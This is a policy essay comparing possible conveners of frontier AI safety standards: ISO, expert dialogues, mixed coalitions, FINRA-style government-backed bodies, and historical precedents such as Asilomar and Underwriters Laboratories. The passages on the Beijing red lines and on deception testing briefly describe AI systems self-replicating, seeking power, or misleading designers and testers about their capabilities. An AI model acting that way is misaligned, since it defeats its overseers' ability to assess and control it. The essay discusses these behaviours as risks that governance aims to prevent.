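Late standards were one reason for the delay, but the EU also presented it as a way to reduce burdens on business and protect competitiveness. Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the law demands too much of high-risk systems and that the EU has only given itself more time. CEN and CENELEC had to turn that law into requirements a company could check, which would have been slow work for any convener.

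Still, the Commission thinks the system needs to change. In October 2026 it proposed cutting the average time for a European standard from six years to four, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026). Even four years is longer than the time between ChatGPT's release and the proposal. The proposal would also set firmer deadlines, make wider use of specifications written elsewhere, and clarify the rules for "common specifications", a fallback for when standards are not ready. A private convener in the United States would have no such fallback.

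There are also doubts about openness. On 27 November 2026 the European Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, asked the European Commission to be more transparent about how the AI standards are developed (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

The European delays are strong evidence that the process is slow, but weaker evidence about frontier expertise, because the delayed standards mainly concern uses such as hiring rather than the dangerous capabilities of the most powerful models. The interviews by Roberts and Ziosi are more useful on expertise. Some large technology companies were very active in AI standards work, but interviewees described OpenAI and several other advanced AI developers as largely absent.

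This absence is partly a choice, and the companies could in principle end it by sending people. But they have little reason to, because a developer that ignores a standard for biological risk testing can sell its model exactly as before. A railway, by contrast, has to use the standard gauge to run its trains on other companies' track. The IETF's success with internet standards is also a doubtful precedent, since computers have to follow a common protocol to communicate.

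Wider participation can make the delays worse. Interviewees said that newcomers who could not attend regularly sometimes reopened subjects the group had nearly agreed on. Work on a new danger also can't start until someone proposes a project on it.

### Faster routes

Defenders of ISO and IEC can reply that these organisations take longest when they draft a full standard from scratch. The 2026 rules provide several quicker routes.

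| Route | Voting time | Majority | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publicly Available Specification, using a document written elsewhere | 8 weeks | Simple majority | Lasts at most six years unless converted |
| Technical Specification, for a new project | 20 weeks, plus drafting | Two-thirds at both votes | The subject is still under development, so it lacks the standing of a full standard |
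| Adoption of an outside document as a full standard | 16 weeks | Two-thirds to begin, then the ordinary enquiry rule | If the text needs immediate changes, the quick route ends |

The last route would suit a division of labour with SAFA. If SAFA wrote a common form for reporting incidents, ANSI, which represents the United States in ISO, could propose it to SC 42 with SAFA's consent. The committee would vote for four weeks on whether to begin, all national bodies would then vote for 12 weeks on the text, and publication would follow within six weeks of approval. This would take about five months, plus some administrative time. To submit documents in its own name, SAFA would first need the committee's recognition, which requires a separate eight-week vote.

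This route is faster because it skips joint drafting, so national bodies can reject SAFA's form but cannot rewrite it. Less urgent comments are held for a later revision. If a change cannot wait, the adoption ends or the document goes back through the ordinary process. Roberts and Ziosi warn that fast procedures bring less scrutiny and a greater risk of corporate capture, a complaint critics also made about the accelerated ballot on Microsoft's OOXML document format. They also think these procedures are still too slow for AI.

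For capability tests, they are probably right. Hassabis wanted tests updated about every three months, and an eight-week ballot would take up more than half of that time before anyone had drafted a question. Roberts and Ziosi therefore want traditional standards organisations to concentrate on "trailing-edge" matters, where practice has settled enough to write down, and to leave "leading-edge" testing methods to consortia and AI safety institutes. They were studying fairness, but their reasoning applies at least as well to dangerous capabilities, where individual tests go out of date quickly but someone still needs to run tests.

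When an ISO or IEC document needs frequent changes, the organisations' management boards can appoint a maintenance agency to keep it current. SC 42 could require developers to run an up-to-date set of tests, which an agency of specialists could revise every quarter. That would solve much of the speed problem, but the agency would then decide what counts as dangerous, and the frontier companies would have a strong incentive to seek seats on it.

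## The case for independent experts and mixed coalitions

Many people at universities and non-profits could keep a set of danger tests up to date, so the specialists who do this don't have to work for a developer. Some people would go further and let outsiders convene the whole discussion, either alone or in a coalition where companies are one party among several.

### What outsiders can offer

The main argument is that outsiders can be more candid. A company that calls a kind of model too dangerous to build may be describing its own next product, which could worry its investors, while a professor has less to lose. In May 2025 the Frontier Model Forum's members would say only that a model past their biosafety threshold "may require" more assessment or safeguards. Scientists had gone much further in October 2023, at the first of the International Dialogues on AI Safety. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer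 of modern AI, called on developers to show that their approach was safe before training a model. Stuart Russell of Berkeley added that if they couldn't, "they cannot build or deploy their systems. Full stop", according to the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*.

Outsiders can also bring rival countries together. When American and Chinese officials meet, anything they concede may bind their governments. Scientists who attend in a personal capacity cannot commit their governments, so they can agree that a danger is real without giving up an advantage. ISO also includes both countries, but through national delegations.

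A neutral host helps bring AI leaders together. Andrew Rogoyski, of the Surrey Institute for People-Centred AI, said King Charles could do this partly because of royal glamour and Britain's standing as an AI pioneer that isn't competing with the United States and China (ABC News, *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles*, 2026).

However, experts usually choose each other. The organisers of an expert meeting can invite whomever they like, because they have no rules like ANSI's on membership and balance.

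### Asilomar, 1975

The best-known precedent is a meeting of biologists at the Asilomar conference centre in California. By 1973 researchers could join DNA from different organisms, and some wanted to put genes from a tumour virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Scientists at a conference that summer voted to raise the danger with the US National Academy of Sciences. The Academy sought advice from Paul Berg, a Stanford biochemist who had planned such an experiment.

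In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off experiments that would give bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics, and experiments that would insert DNA from animal viruses. They also asked the National Institutes of Health, the main US funder of biomedical research, to write guidelines. As far as anyone knows, scientists kept to the pause for the seven months until the conference, although nobody had threatened to punish them. This is probably the best evidence from Asilomar that experts can restrain their own field. But the pause was short, and it covered a small community in which many of the people able to do the experiments knew each other.

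Berg's organising committee invited about 150 people to the February 1975 conference. Most were molecular biologists, with a few lawyers and more than a dozen journalists. NIH and the National Science Foundation paid for it. The organisers kept biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes off the agenda, which made agreement easier. Science for the People, a group of left-wing scientists, objected in an open letter that the public had no part in the decision.

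The participants agreed to end the pause and match each experiment to one of four levels of containment. Work with genes from warm-blooded animals, for example, needed a moderate-risk laboratory, with safety cabinets and lower air pressure than its surroundings. The work also needed weakened bacteria that could hardly survive outside the lab. Nobody had yet produced bacteria weak enough, so this work had to wait. They also ruled out a few experiments for the time being, such as copying DNA from highly dangerous germs.

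Not everyone wanted rules. James Watson had signed the 1974 letter but now thought the pause should simply end. Joshua Lederberg, another Nobel laureate, feared that guidelines would turn into law. The organisers wrote a statement overnight and presented it on the last morning. After some argument, the participants voted on it by show of hands, and only a few opposed it. The objectors got a hearing but had no right of appeal, and the organisers kept control of the final report.

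NIH's new advisory committee met the day after the conference and adopted the statement as interim rules. In June 1976 NIH issued its own guidelines, which were stricter in some ways. Scientists who took NIH money had to follow them. Martin Cline of UCLA lost several grants for breaking the rules in 1980, when he tried gene therapy on two patients abroad. Companies without NIH money could legally ignore the guidelines, though many said they would comply.

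The scientists worked out the rules, but after 1976 much of the rules' force came from NIH's control over grants. Frontier AI has no equivalent funder, because developers pay for their own research.

Even the biologists had some stake in the outcome. In November 1974, between the letter and the conference, Stanford applied for a patent on the basic technique. The inventors, Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, had both signed the letter, and Boyer co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976.

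### The International Dialogues and the Singapore Consensus

The International Dialogues on AI Safety are the closest AI equivalent to a meeting of scientists without companies in charge. The first took place at Ditchley Park in England, shortly before the British government's AI summit at Bletchley Park. The leading figures included Bengio, Russell and Andrew Yao, a Chinese Turing Award winner. The organisers worked with the Center for Human-Compatible AI, the research non-profit FAR AI and the Ditchley Foundation, a charity that hosts private talks on international affairs. All three rely largely on grants and donations.

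Later meetings took place in Beijing, Venice and Shanghai. At each one, a small invited group spent a few days or less in discussion and then published a short statement, which the participants signed as individuals. In Beijing, in March 2024, they agreed on five "red lines". They said that no AI system should:

- copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help;
- take actions that unduly increase its own power;
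- substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction;
- carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks on its own;
- consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could cross the other four lines.

Scientists from both China and the West signed, which is an achievement. But none of them could commit a government or a company, so the red lines don't bind the governments and companies that could cross them.

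The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities drew on a broader group. Singapore's government convened the meeting in April 2025, when many AI researchers were already in the city for a large academic conference. More than 100 people from 11 countries took part, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Tsinghua University in Beijing. A planning committee of academics, including Bengio, Russell and Tsinghua's Xue Lan, prepared a draft, and the participants commented on it. The organisers published the result in May.

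The Singapore paper sorts technical research into three areas: building trustworthy systems, assessing their risks, and controlling them after release. It names the individuals who contributed but doesn't commit them or their employers to doing any of the research. Such a varied group could agree partly because the paper focuses on work that even competitors would want to share, such as better ways to verify that a system is safe, and doesn't require anyone to delay a model.

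Singapore's part also shows that a government can host a process without giving it any of the five kinds of government backing.

### The Dumfries House Principles

King Charles convened a meeting of AI leaders at Dumfries House in Scotland in September 2026. *King Charles's AI guest list, and what it is not for* (Stan, 2026) reports that the guest list had about 30 names and that a royal official said beforehand that the King would listen rather than give his views. *King Charles Unveils 10 AI Rules Agreed With Google, Nvidia and OpenAI* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the guests included Nvidia's Jensen Huang, Hassabis, OpenAI's finance chief Sarah Friar and the UK's AI minister.

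*King Charles's AI summit produces 10 principles for human-centred AI* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Ditchley Foundation organised the meeting and then developed a text in confidential talks with the participants. Ditchley published ten principles on 4 December. *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (Ditchley Foundation, 2026) says the contributors include people from Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon, as well as from government, universities, civil society and philanthropy. Ditchley does not say there who paid for the work, but it does say that its programme in general depends on philanthropists, foundations and organisations.

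Accounts differ on whether anyone signed. LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, cites the BBC for a list of signatories that includes Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft. But KBY Technologies' *Dumfries House Principles* cites AI Weekly, whose royal sources described the companies' part as "voluntary support" rather than formal endorsement. The second account seems more likely because Ditchley named contributors, not signatories.

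The difference matters less because the principles are not binding. They carry no penalties, and nobody is responsible for checking whether companies follow them, as Thesis9's *Are the King's 'Machina Carta' AI Rules Legally Binding?* (2026) points out.

The King said that the talks had involved "robust debate, and on occasion, disagreement". The talks were confidential, unlike those at Asilomar, which journalists attended. Confidentiality may have helped company representatives speak freely, but it means outsiders can't tell what the disagreements were or who gave way.

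### The Partnership on AI

Amazon, Facebook, Google, DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft founded the Partnership on AI in 2016, and Apple joined soon afterwards. The companies provided its initial funding and invited universities, charities and campaign groups to join. In early 2017 the Partnership announced a board with equal numbers of company and non-company members. One of the non-company members was Dario Amodei of OpenAI, which was then a non-profit. A balanced board can therefore become unbalanced when a member's organisation changes, even if nobody breaks a rule.

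Access Now, a digital rights group, resigned from the Partnership in October 2020. Its leaders said they had learned from other members but had not seen the Partnership change companies' attitudes or get them to consult civil society systematically. They also said the role of civil society groups within the Partnership was shrinking. They wanted a ban on facial recognition that enables mass surveillance, a position the Partnership had not taken.

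One resignation doesn't prove that the Partnership had no influence, and many other non-profits stayed. But Access Now's complaint is serious for any mixed coalition. The non-profits could speak in meetings but couldn't make a company respond, while the companies could point to the non-profits' presence as a sign of broad support. The Partnership has also struggled to include organizations from rival countries. The Chinese company Baidu joined in 2018 and left in 2020.

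### Principles and testable practices

Critics object that groups like these produce principles nobody can test. KBY Technologies says this of the Dumfries House principle that AI should be "safe, honest and transparent by design". Almost any product could meet that principle, because nobody has defined a test for it.

One test of the objection is whether an auditor with full access to an organisation could tell if it follows a typical provision from each text.

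| Text | Provision | Could an auditor check it? |
|---|---|---|
| Asilomar statement, 1975 | Keep moderate-risk laboratories at lower air pressure than their surroundings | Yes, with a gauge |
| Beijing statement, 2024 | No AI system should improve itself without explicit human approval | Partly, after someone defines "improve" and "approval" |
| Singapore Consensus, 2025 | Develop better ways to assess dangerous capabilities | No, because it is a goal for researchers |
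| Dumfries House Principles, 2026 | Let people appeal to a human about the most consequential decisions | Mostly, after someone lists the decisions |
| Partnership on AI's guidance on releasing models, 2023 | Release the most capable models in stages | Mostly, after someone defines the stages |

The objection is fair for most of the AI texts, but not all. Thesis9, citing Politico, describes "practical implications" under each Dumfries House principle. These are more specific than the principles themselves and include the provision on appeals. The Partnership has gone further in some areas. Its 2023 guidance varies with a model's capabilities and planned release, and it launched a public database of AI incidents in 2020. However, it still can't make its members follow the guidance.

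The Beijing provision shows how much work remains to turn a principle into a test. Suppose a model proposes 200 changes to the code that will train its successor, and an engineer approves them all at once after reading ten. Auditors might disagree about whether that counts as explicit human approval. To settle this, someone would have to decide how many changes a person must read and whether a successor counts as the same system.

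The biologists at Asilomar could be precise partly because they did the experiments themselves and could borrow methods from laboratories that already handled dangerous germs. Independent experts have a harder job because they depend on AI companies for knowledge of the newest models. A mixed coalition can include people with that knowledge, but their employers then have a say in the text.

### The reply: agreement on dangers comes first

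Defenders of expert groups reply that shared vocabulary and agreed dangers have to come before standards. Suppose two developers each report finding no deception in a new model, but one tested whether the model lies to users and the other tested whether it hides its abilities from testers. The results can't be compared, and a standard that just said "test for deception" would let both companies pass. The fifth Beijing red line is narrower, and a test writer could start from it, because it concerns misleading designers or regulators about specific dangers.

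Asilomar supports this reply, since NIH's guidelines appeared only 16 months after the conference and kept its basic idea of matching containment to risk. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, has a similar sequence in mind for AI. According to *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), it plans to work with developers on best practice that could "later inform formal technical standards", and it does not want to impose requirements itself. Mixed coalitions can also reach testable rules on their own, as the Forest Stewardship Council has done for forest certification.

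It is harder to show that the AI statements have had this effect. The Beijing red lines on weapons and cyberattacks resemble the capability thresholds in companies' safety rules, but Anthropic and OpenAI both published their first versions in 2023, before the Beijing meeting. The scientists may have influenced later versions, or the scientists and companies may just have been worried about the same things.

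The reply also depends on someone taking the next step. The Asilomar organisers had asked NIH to do so before the conference met. Ditchley has promised to keep supporting international efforts on AI, but its announcement doesn't assign any organisation to turn the ten principles into tests. Sir John Lazar, president of the Royal Academy of Engineering, said at Ditchley that it was "on us", meaning engineers, to turn the principles into responsible practice. Many of the engineers who could do this for frontier models work for the developers. Russell welcomed the principles but told the BBC that companies can't keep acting as though they alone decide what happens.

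## The case that no private convener is credible without government backing

People who hold the fourth view doubt that a private body can make a frontier developer follow a rule if doing so means losing money or its lead. They accept that companies, standards committees and scientists can write sensible rules. But Russell's complaint about companies deciding everything themselves would apply to any convener that companies are free to ignore.

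Graham Steele, a former US Treasury official, draws this lesson from finance in *Financial Crises Teach Us ...* (2026). He accepts that a self-regulatory organisation could help to govern AI, but thinks it should be only "a small part of a broader regulatory framework" (quoted in the Roosevelt Institute's *The Art of Evading Regulation*, 2026). He worries about locking in a system that benefits a few incumbents and their investors at the public's expense. The institute's president, Wilkins, wants workers and civil society groups to have a say as well as public officials (*Fear Itself*, 2026). Tom Wheeler, a former head of the US communications regulator, also argues that self-regulation is not enough in *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation*. He is concerned with how to get AI companies to make decisions in the public interest.

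The 2008 financial crisis fits this argument well. From 2004 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, supervised the five biggest investment banks under a programme that they had chosen to join and could leave. By late September 2008 Lehman Brothers was bankrupt, Bear Stearns and Merrill Lynch had agreed to sell themselves to other banks, and the other two had moved under Federal Reserve supervision. The SEC's chairman, Christopher Cox, closed the programme and said it was clear that "voluntary regulation does not work". The SEC had also supervised the banks poorly, though, so the right to leave was probably not the only problem.

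### How FINRA works

Almost everyone who wants a public regulator to oversee an industry body for AI cites FINRA, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority. FINRA is a private non-profit, but US law requires nearly every brokerage firm that deals with the public to join a registered association of brokers, and FINRA is the only one. A firm that dislikes FINRA's rules therefore can't resign and keep trading.

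FINRA's board can propose a rule but usually can't put it into force. The SEC publishes the proposal, invites comments and normally has 45 days to approve it, reject it or open a longer review. A contested rule can take up to 240 days. Some routine changes take effect as soon as FINRA files them. The SEC can also amend FINRA's rules itself. FINRA (2026) reported that its board approved five rule proposals at one meeting in March.

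FINRA also inspects its members and can demand records and testimony. If its staff think a firm has cheated customers, they bring a case before a hearing panel, which can fine, suspend or expel the firm. The firm can appeal to a council inside FINRA, then to the SEC, and finally to a federal court. An appeal to the SEC normally puts a fine on hold, but not an expulsion.

These powers can apply to people who never registered. Eric Smith, the founder of a financial firm, argued that FINRA had no authority over him because he had never registered with it. A federal appeals court ruled against him in June 2026, according to InvestmentNews' *Court rules firm owner can't dodge FINRA, then flags jury-trial doubts* (2026).

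### The 1996 case against FINRA's predecessor

SEC supervision did not prevent problems at FINRA's predecessor, the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD). NASD owned and policed the Nasdaq stock market, where dealers quoted prices in eighths of a dollar and earned the gap between their buying and selling prices. In 1994 the economists William Christie and Paul Schultz found that for 70 of 100 heavily traded Nasdaq shares, dealers almost never quoted odd eighths, such as 1/8 or 3/8, which kept the gap at 25 cents or more. An investor who bought and then sold 1,000 of these shares lost at least $250 to the gap, compared with $125 if it had been one-eighth.

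In August 1996 the SEC censured NASD, finding that NASD had failed to oversee the market properly and that dealers had too much influence over how it regulated them. NASD agreed to spend an extra $100 million on enforcement over five years and to give people from outside the industry at least half the seats on its board.

FINRA, which replaced NASD in 2007, goes slightly further and gives public members 12 board seats, the industry 10 and its chief executive one. *FINRA Governance Review*, by PIABA, an association of lawyers who represent investors, describes the public majority as a check on the risk that FINRA will behave like a cartel, but warns that the check fails if the public members aren't independent enough. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* mentions a similar worry about "composition drift", in which public members' own conflicts of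 interest gradually pull a board away from the public's priorities.

The 1996 case gives the fourth view only partial support. NASD had been under SEC supervision for more than 50 years, yet its dealers still gained too much influence. But the SEC could investigate, publish its findings and make NASD change its board. If SAFA's founders came to dominate it in the same way, outsiders could complain, but no official would have clear authority to reorganise it.

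### What SAFA would lack

FINRA has all five kinds of government backing. SAFA, as unnamed sources described it in September, would have almost none.

| Kind of backing | FINRA | SAFA, as reported |
|---|---|---|
| Delegated authority | Nearly all brokerage firms must join, and FINRA can demand their records | Companies may stay out, and SAFA has no legal right to see a model or a company's records |
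| Public review | The SEC approves most rules, can change them and hears appeals | No government body reviews its rules or hears appeals |
| Compulsory funding | Members must pay fees | Companies pay if they choose to |
| Legal protection | Courts generally reject damages claims over its regulatory work | None of its own, though it might qualify for the 2004 statute on standards organisations |
| Penalties | Fines, suspension, and expulsion that can close a firm | Not set out; expulsion would not stop a company from selling its models |

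SAFA could get some of these powers by contract. Each member might agree to open its models to testers, accept fines, and deposit $50 million that it would lose by leaving early. A court would probably enforce a reasonable agreement. But a company that never joined would owe nothing, and a member with a very valuable model might lose less by forfeiting the $50 million than by accepting a three-month delay.

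Access to models is perhaps the most important gap. The Council on Foreign Relations article, whose authors include former AI chiefs from the National Security Agency and the government's standards institute, notes that companies now decide what outside testers may see. They grant access one release at a time, under non-disclosure agreements. A tester that fails a company's model may worry about losing access to the next one.

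The same article raises a security problem that a contract couldn't solve. An organisation with early access to every leading American model would be one of the world's most attractive targets for spies. Its results could also be sensitive, since a report on how a model helped design a weapon might help someone build one. FINRA has never had to deal with this, because its inspections don't produce national security secrets. Only a government can classify such a report or give staff the clearance to read it. But the article also warns that too much secrecy could make the organisation, in effect, an arm of the intelligence agencies.

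### Whether Congress could delegate the power

If Congress gave an AI body FINRA's powers, opponents would probably challenge it in court. In *Congress Cannot Copy and Paste FINRA into AI*, Frazier (2026) explains that Congress generally can't give a private organisation coercive power without government supervision. Courts have let private bodies help regulate when public officials supervise them and make the final decisions.

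Horse racing shows that the legal details of government backing matter. In 2020 Congress let a private authority write national safety and anti-doping rules for the sport, under the oversight of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). A federal appeals court held the arrangement unconstitutional in November 2022 because the FTC could reject the authority's rules but not change them. Congress gave the FTC the power to change the rules the next month, and the litigation continued over the authority's enforcement powers.

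Courts have also questioned how FINRA disciplines its members. In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* (2024), a federal appeals court concluded at an early stage that FINRA probably could not expel a firm through a fast-track process before the SEC had reviewed the merits. A brokerage firm usually can't do business without FINRA membership. Eric Smith lost his case, but the court in that case ended its ruling with doubts about jury trials that could affect how the SEC and FINRA run their cases.

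The reasoning in *Alpine* would also apply to an AI body if the law required its certificate before a release. If the body refused to certify a model that cost $2 billion to develop, a federal agency would probably have to review that decision before it took effect. Hassabis wanted the tests updated every 90 days, so a 90-day review would last a full update cycle.

Frazier thinks the main difficulty is deciding how closely the government should supervise a private body. Too little supervision lets the body use public power without answering to the public, but more supervision brings the approvals, appeals and delays that self-regulation was meant to avoid. He argues that securities self-regulation, FINRA's field, has already moved a long way toward closer supervision. In the 1930s the SEC's chairman, William O. Douglas, wanted the stock exchanges to lead while the government kept "the shotgun,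 so to speak, behind the door". After self-regulation fell short, Congress gave the SEC much more power in 1975 to review disciplinary decisions and change the exchanges' rules.

He proposes dividing the work between private organisations and a federal agency. Private organisations would research, write standards, test models and audit companies. The agency would make, or promptly review, any decision to force disclosure, punish a company or block a release. He also proposes several "mini-FINRAs", each under an agency that already has expertise in its field, such as the health department for biological risks. CAISI would decide which models count as frontier and set the minimum tests for all of them.

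Specialised bodies could well be better at testing, but a developer might have to satisfy three or four of them before releasing one frontier model, because the model can write code, answer questions about viruses and act on its own. That could use up much of the time Frazier hopes to save. The Council on Foreign Relations article proposes a different division of work, with separate organisations to write safety specifications, build testing tools and evaluate models.

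A purely voluntary SAFA would avoid most of these constitutional problems because it couldn't compel anyone, but its critics doubt it for the same reason.

### The federal plan and the White House accord

The US government came closest to backing an industry body in July 2026. The Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), a Bloomberg report based on unnamed sources, describes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's plan for an AI body under the SEC. The plan would have given Wall Street and Silicon Valley a larger part in setting safety standards. Financial firms wanted protection from AI-assisted cyberattacks, and developers wanted more consistent treatment from the government.

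The plan had reached Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, but President Trump had not yet reviewed it. It was still unclear how the body would be funded, what tests it would use or how closely the SEC would supervise it. The draft executive order later stalled inside the administration.

At the end of September the White House announced the much weaker "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns the developer xAI, signed it after their chief executives met Trump. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign it.

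Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes four points on independent audits and internal controls. The companies promised to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment (whether the models behave as their developers intend). They would give oversight staff enough power to stop models from hacking into computer systems. Outside evaluators would assess the companies, and an independent committee of each company's board would review internal reports on the controls.

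The White House announced no way to enforce the agreement. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing". He listed the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that could deal with misuse of AI, but left out the FTC, which can sue companies that deceive consumers by breaking public promises. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg said the agreement was only a start. He and Nvidia's Jensen Huang had reportedly resisted a federal body, so their signatures suggest that the agreement committed them to much less than such a body would have.

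The accord originally had no dates. In December the companies agreed on some with the Super Intelligence Force, the administration's AI task force, as Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports. By 31 December 2026 each company should:

- form an internal team to monitor model safety;
- hire an external auditor;
- announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls.

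By 31 January 2027, each should have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

Dates make it easier to see whether a company has kept its word, but most of the commitments are still easy to meet. A company could hire an auditor on 31 December and meet the deadline even if the first report arrived two years later, because the audit itself has no deadline. Each company also sets its own minimum standards, so one that requires a person to approve every experiment an AI agent runs and one that requires only a monthly review could both meet the 31 January deadline.

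The accord therefore has a government convener but, like the Singapore Consensus, none of the five kinds of government backing. Ignoring the promises might still embarrass a company, because the president's name is on them. The strength of that deterrent depends on whether this president, or a later one, is willing to criticise a large American company in public.

### The December bills

Members of Congress have proposed stronger powers. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills that were under consideration in early December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up tests for advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

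| Bill | Who tests the models | How the government could stop a release |
|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act (Senator Schiff) | Independent verification organisations | A developer needs approval before releasing an advanced model |
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Trahan) | Independent verification organisations | The government can block a dangerous model, but sets no binding safety standards |
| SAFE AI Act (Representatives Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Models must meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary can block a release |

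Independent verification organisations would do the technical work from outside the government. Like FINRA, these bills would combine private expertise with public power, but a verifier would not represent the industry it checks. A private convener could still be useful under such a law, for instance by getting verifiers and developers to agree on how to run a test. If one verifier gave a model an hour to attempt a cyberattack and another gave it a week, they might well reach opposite conclusions.

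The SAFE AI Act relies least on private bodies. It would let CAISI limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities and require a set level of human oversight, which could amount to a ban on fully automated AI research. It would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against other people.

Hashim and colleagues consider timing the bill's biggest weakness. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most of the other measures would take 18 months to come into effect. Even if the bill became law in January 2027, they would not apply until July 2028.

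The SAFE AI Act is also still a discussion draft, although it is the only one of the three bills with sponsors from both parties. According to Duball, Trump still opposed federal legislation when the companies signed the accord. The bills show what government backing could look like, but a convener that starts work in early 2027 will probably have to begin without it.

### Expertise and political control

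Some people think voluntary commitments are the right place to start. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) calls the White House accord "in many ways a positive step" but says it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. His qualified welcome is not very surprising, since he writes for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that usually prefers voluntary arrangements to regulation.

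City Journal, a conservative magazine, argues that self-regulation offers the best prospect for sensible measures. It says the biggest hurdle is getting the companies to collaborate, because the industry is "wired for competition", but predicts that political hostility to AI will push them together. If that is right, the threat of a law may achieve some of what its supporters want from the law itself. The companies could then become less willing to collaborate if Congress lost interest.

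A more serious reply is that the government doesn't know enough. Frazier's paper *Move Fast and Delegate Things*, whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny* (2026), argues that the government has little AI expertise compared with the companies, has slow procedures, and is poorly equipped for the research that better tests would need. Government approval of a test adds little if the officials approving it can't tell whether the test is good.

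This is a good argument against having officials write every test, but a weaker one against government backing. The SEC leaves much of the work of inspecting brokerage firms to FINRA and keeps the power to review the results. The MONITOR and FRONTIER bills would similarly leave the testing to outsiders. The government would still need to employ some experts to judge their work, and it competes for them with companies that pay far more.

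Political control could also make a convener less credible. The government exercised such control in June 2026, when an export-control order froze Anthropic's most powerful models. Claims Journal reports that OpenAI also made significant changes to a model at the government's request before releasing it, and that both companies thought the government's demands were excessive for the safety problems it had found. Brookings' *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance* describes the order as a "kill switch" and warns that an administration with such unchecked power would ignore any new safety framework when that suited its short-term goals. A standards body that depended on the same officials might face pressure to go easy on a company the president liked or fail one he disliked.

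However, Brookings wants Congress to address political interference by law, holding export controls to the same standards as the rest of AI regulation. A private convener would not remove the danger, because the government could still freeze a model that had passed all of SAFA's tests. A statute that set fixed deadlines, required officials to publish their reasons and allowed appeals to a court would restrain officials as well as companies. Political interference is therefore a strong argument against informal government backing, such as a private request from the White House, but a weaker one against backing set out in law.

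Winning acceptance from other countries is harder. Frazier's abstract suggests that they may accept an independent system of tests more readily than one run only by the US government. According to the Council on Foreign Relations article, allies in Brussels, London, Seoul and Tokyo are likely to hesitate over an American body that industry pays for. A private SAFA would avoid the objection to US government control but not the objection to an industry-funded American body. A body modelled on FINRA could face both, because industry would fund it and an American regulator would oversee it.

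Since August 2026, the EU's AI Act has let the European Commission evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their sale in the EU, and fine their developers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers don't give SAFA's rules legal force or stop a company from releasing a model only in the United States. But American developers that sell in Europe already have a public regulator that can punish them, whatever Congress decides.

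## How private bodies have won acceptance without a legal mandate

Some private standards have become very hard for companies to ignore, even though no law required them at first. Underwriters Laboratories (UL) has tested electrical goods and building materials since the 1890s, when fire insurers paid for its first laboratory. The internet runs on protocols from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), and the Forest Stewardship Council (FSC) sets rules for certifying timber. None of these bodies could force companies to comply, and they succeeded, as far as they did, because others who had power over those companies had a reason to use it.

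### Underwriters Laboratories and the fire insurers

In 1892, insurers considered refusing to cover the coming Chicago World's Fair, whose Palace of Electricity had a tangle of untried wiring close to walls of plaster and jute. Chicago's insurers sent for William Merrill, a young engineer who inspected wiring for fire insurers in Boston. They then agreed to write the policies, partly because of his inspections, according to Underwriters Laboratories' authorised history, *Engineering Progress* (2016).

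Merrill had already urged his Boston employers to test electrical products before they went on sale, but they had turned him down. He found more support in Chicago. According to UL Research Institutes' *Our History*, he opened a laboratory there above a fire station in 1894, with two employees, $350 of equipment and money from two regional insurers' groups. His first report, on asbestos paper, confirmed the maker's claim that it was fireproof but not the claim that it was non-absorbent.

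Brearley (1923) writes in *A Symbol of Safety*, a book to which UL held the copyright, that the insurers set up the laboratory out of "pure self-interest". An insurer that underestimated a product's danger would lose money on fires, and one that overestimated it would charge its customers too much. Insurers therefore mostly wanted accurate results, whereas manufacturers wanted their products to pass. This is probably the main reason outsiders trusted the tests.

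Underwriters Laboratories (UL) won acceptance in stages. The insurers' national association began contributing to the laboratory, which carried out 75 tests in 1895 on a budget of $3,000. Two years later, according to Lytton's *Competitive Third-Party Regulation* (2014), its founder, William Merrill, sent insurers and city fire officials a list of approved electrical devices. In 1906 UL introduced a label for products that passed, and its inspectors began visiting factories to check that later goods matched the tested sample. Manufacturers used 50 million labels in 1915 and were using 50 million a month by 1922.

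Insurers gave the UL label much of its force by making cover conditional on UL-approved building materials. Dealers came to care about it too. At a Brooklyn auction in early 1922, a box of electrical receptacles sold for $10 a hundred after the auctioneer said they were approved. When the buyer found that UL had not listed them, the auctioneer had to sell them again, and the best bid was $4. Brearley, who tells the story, was promoting UL and had reason to pick a flattering example, but the sale shows how a mark can affect a price without any official being involved.

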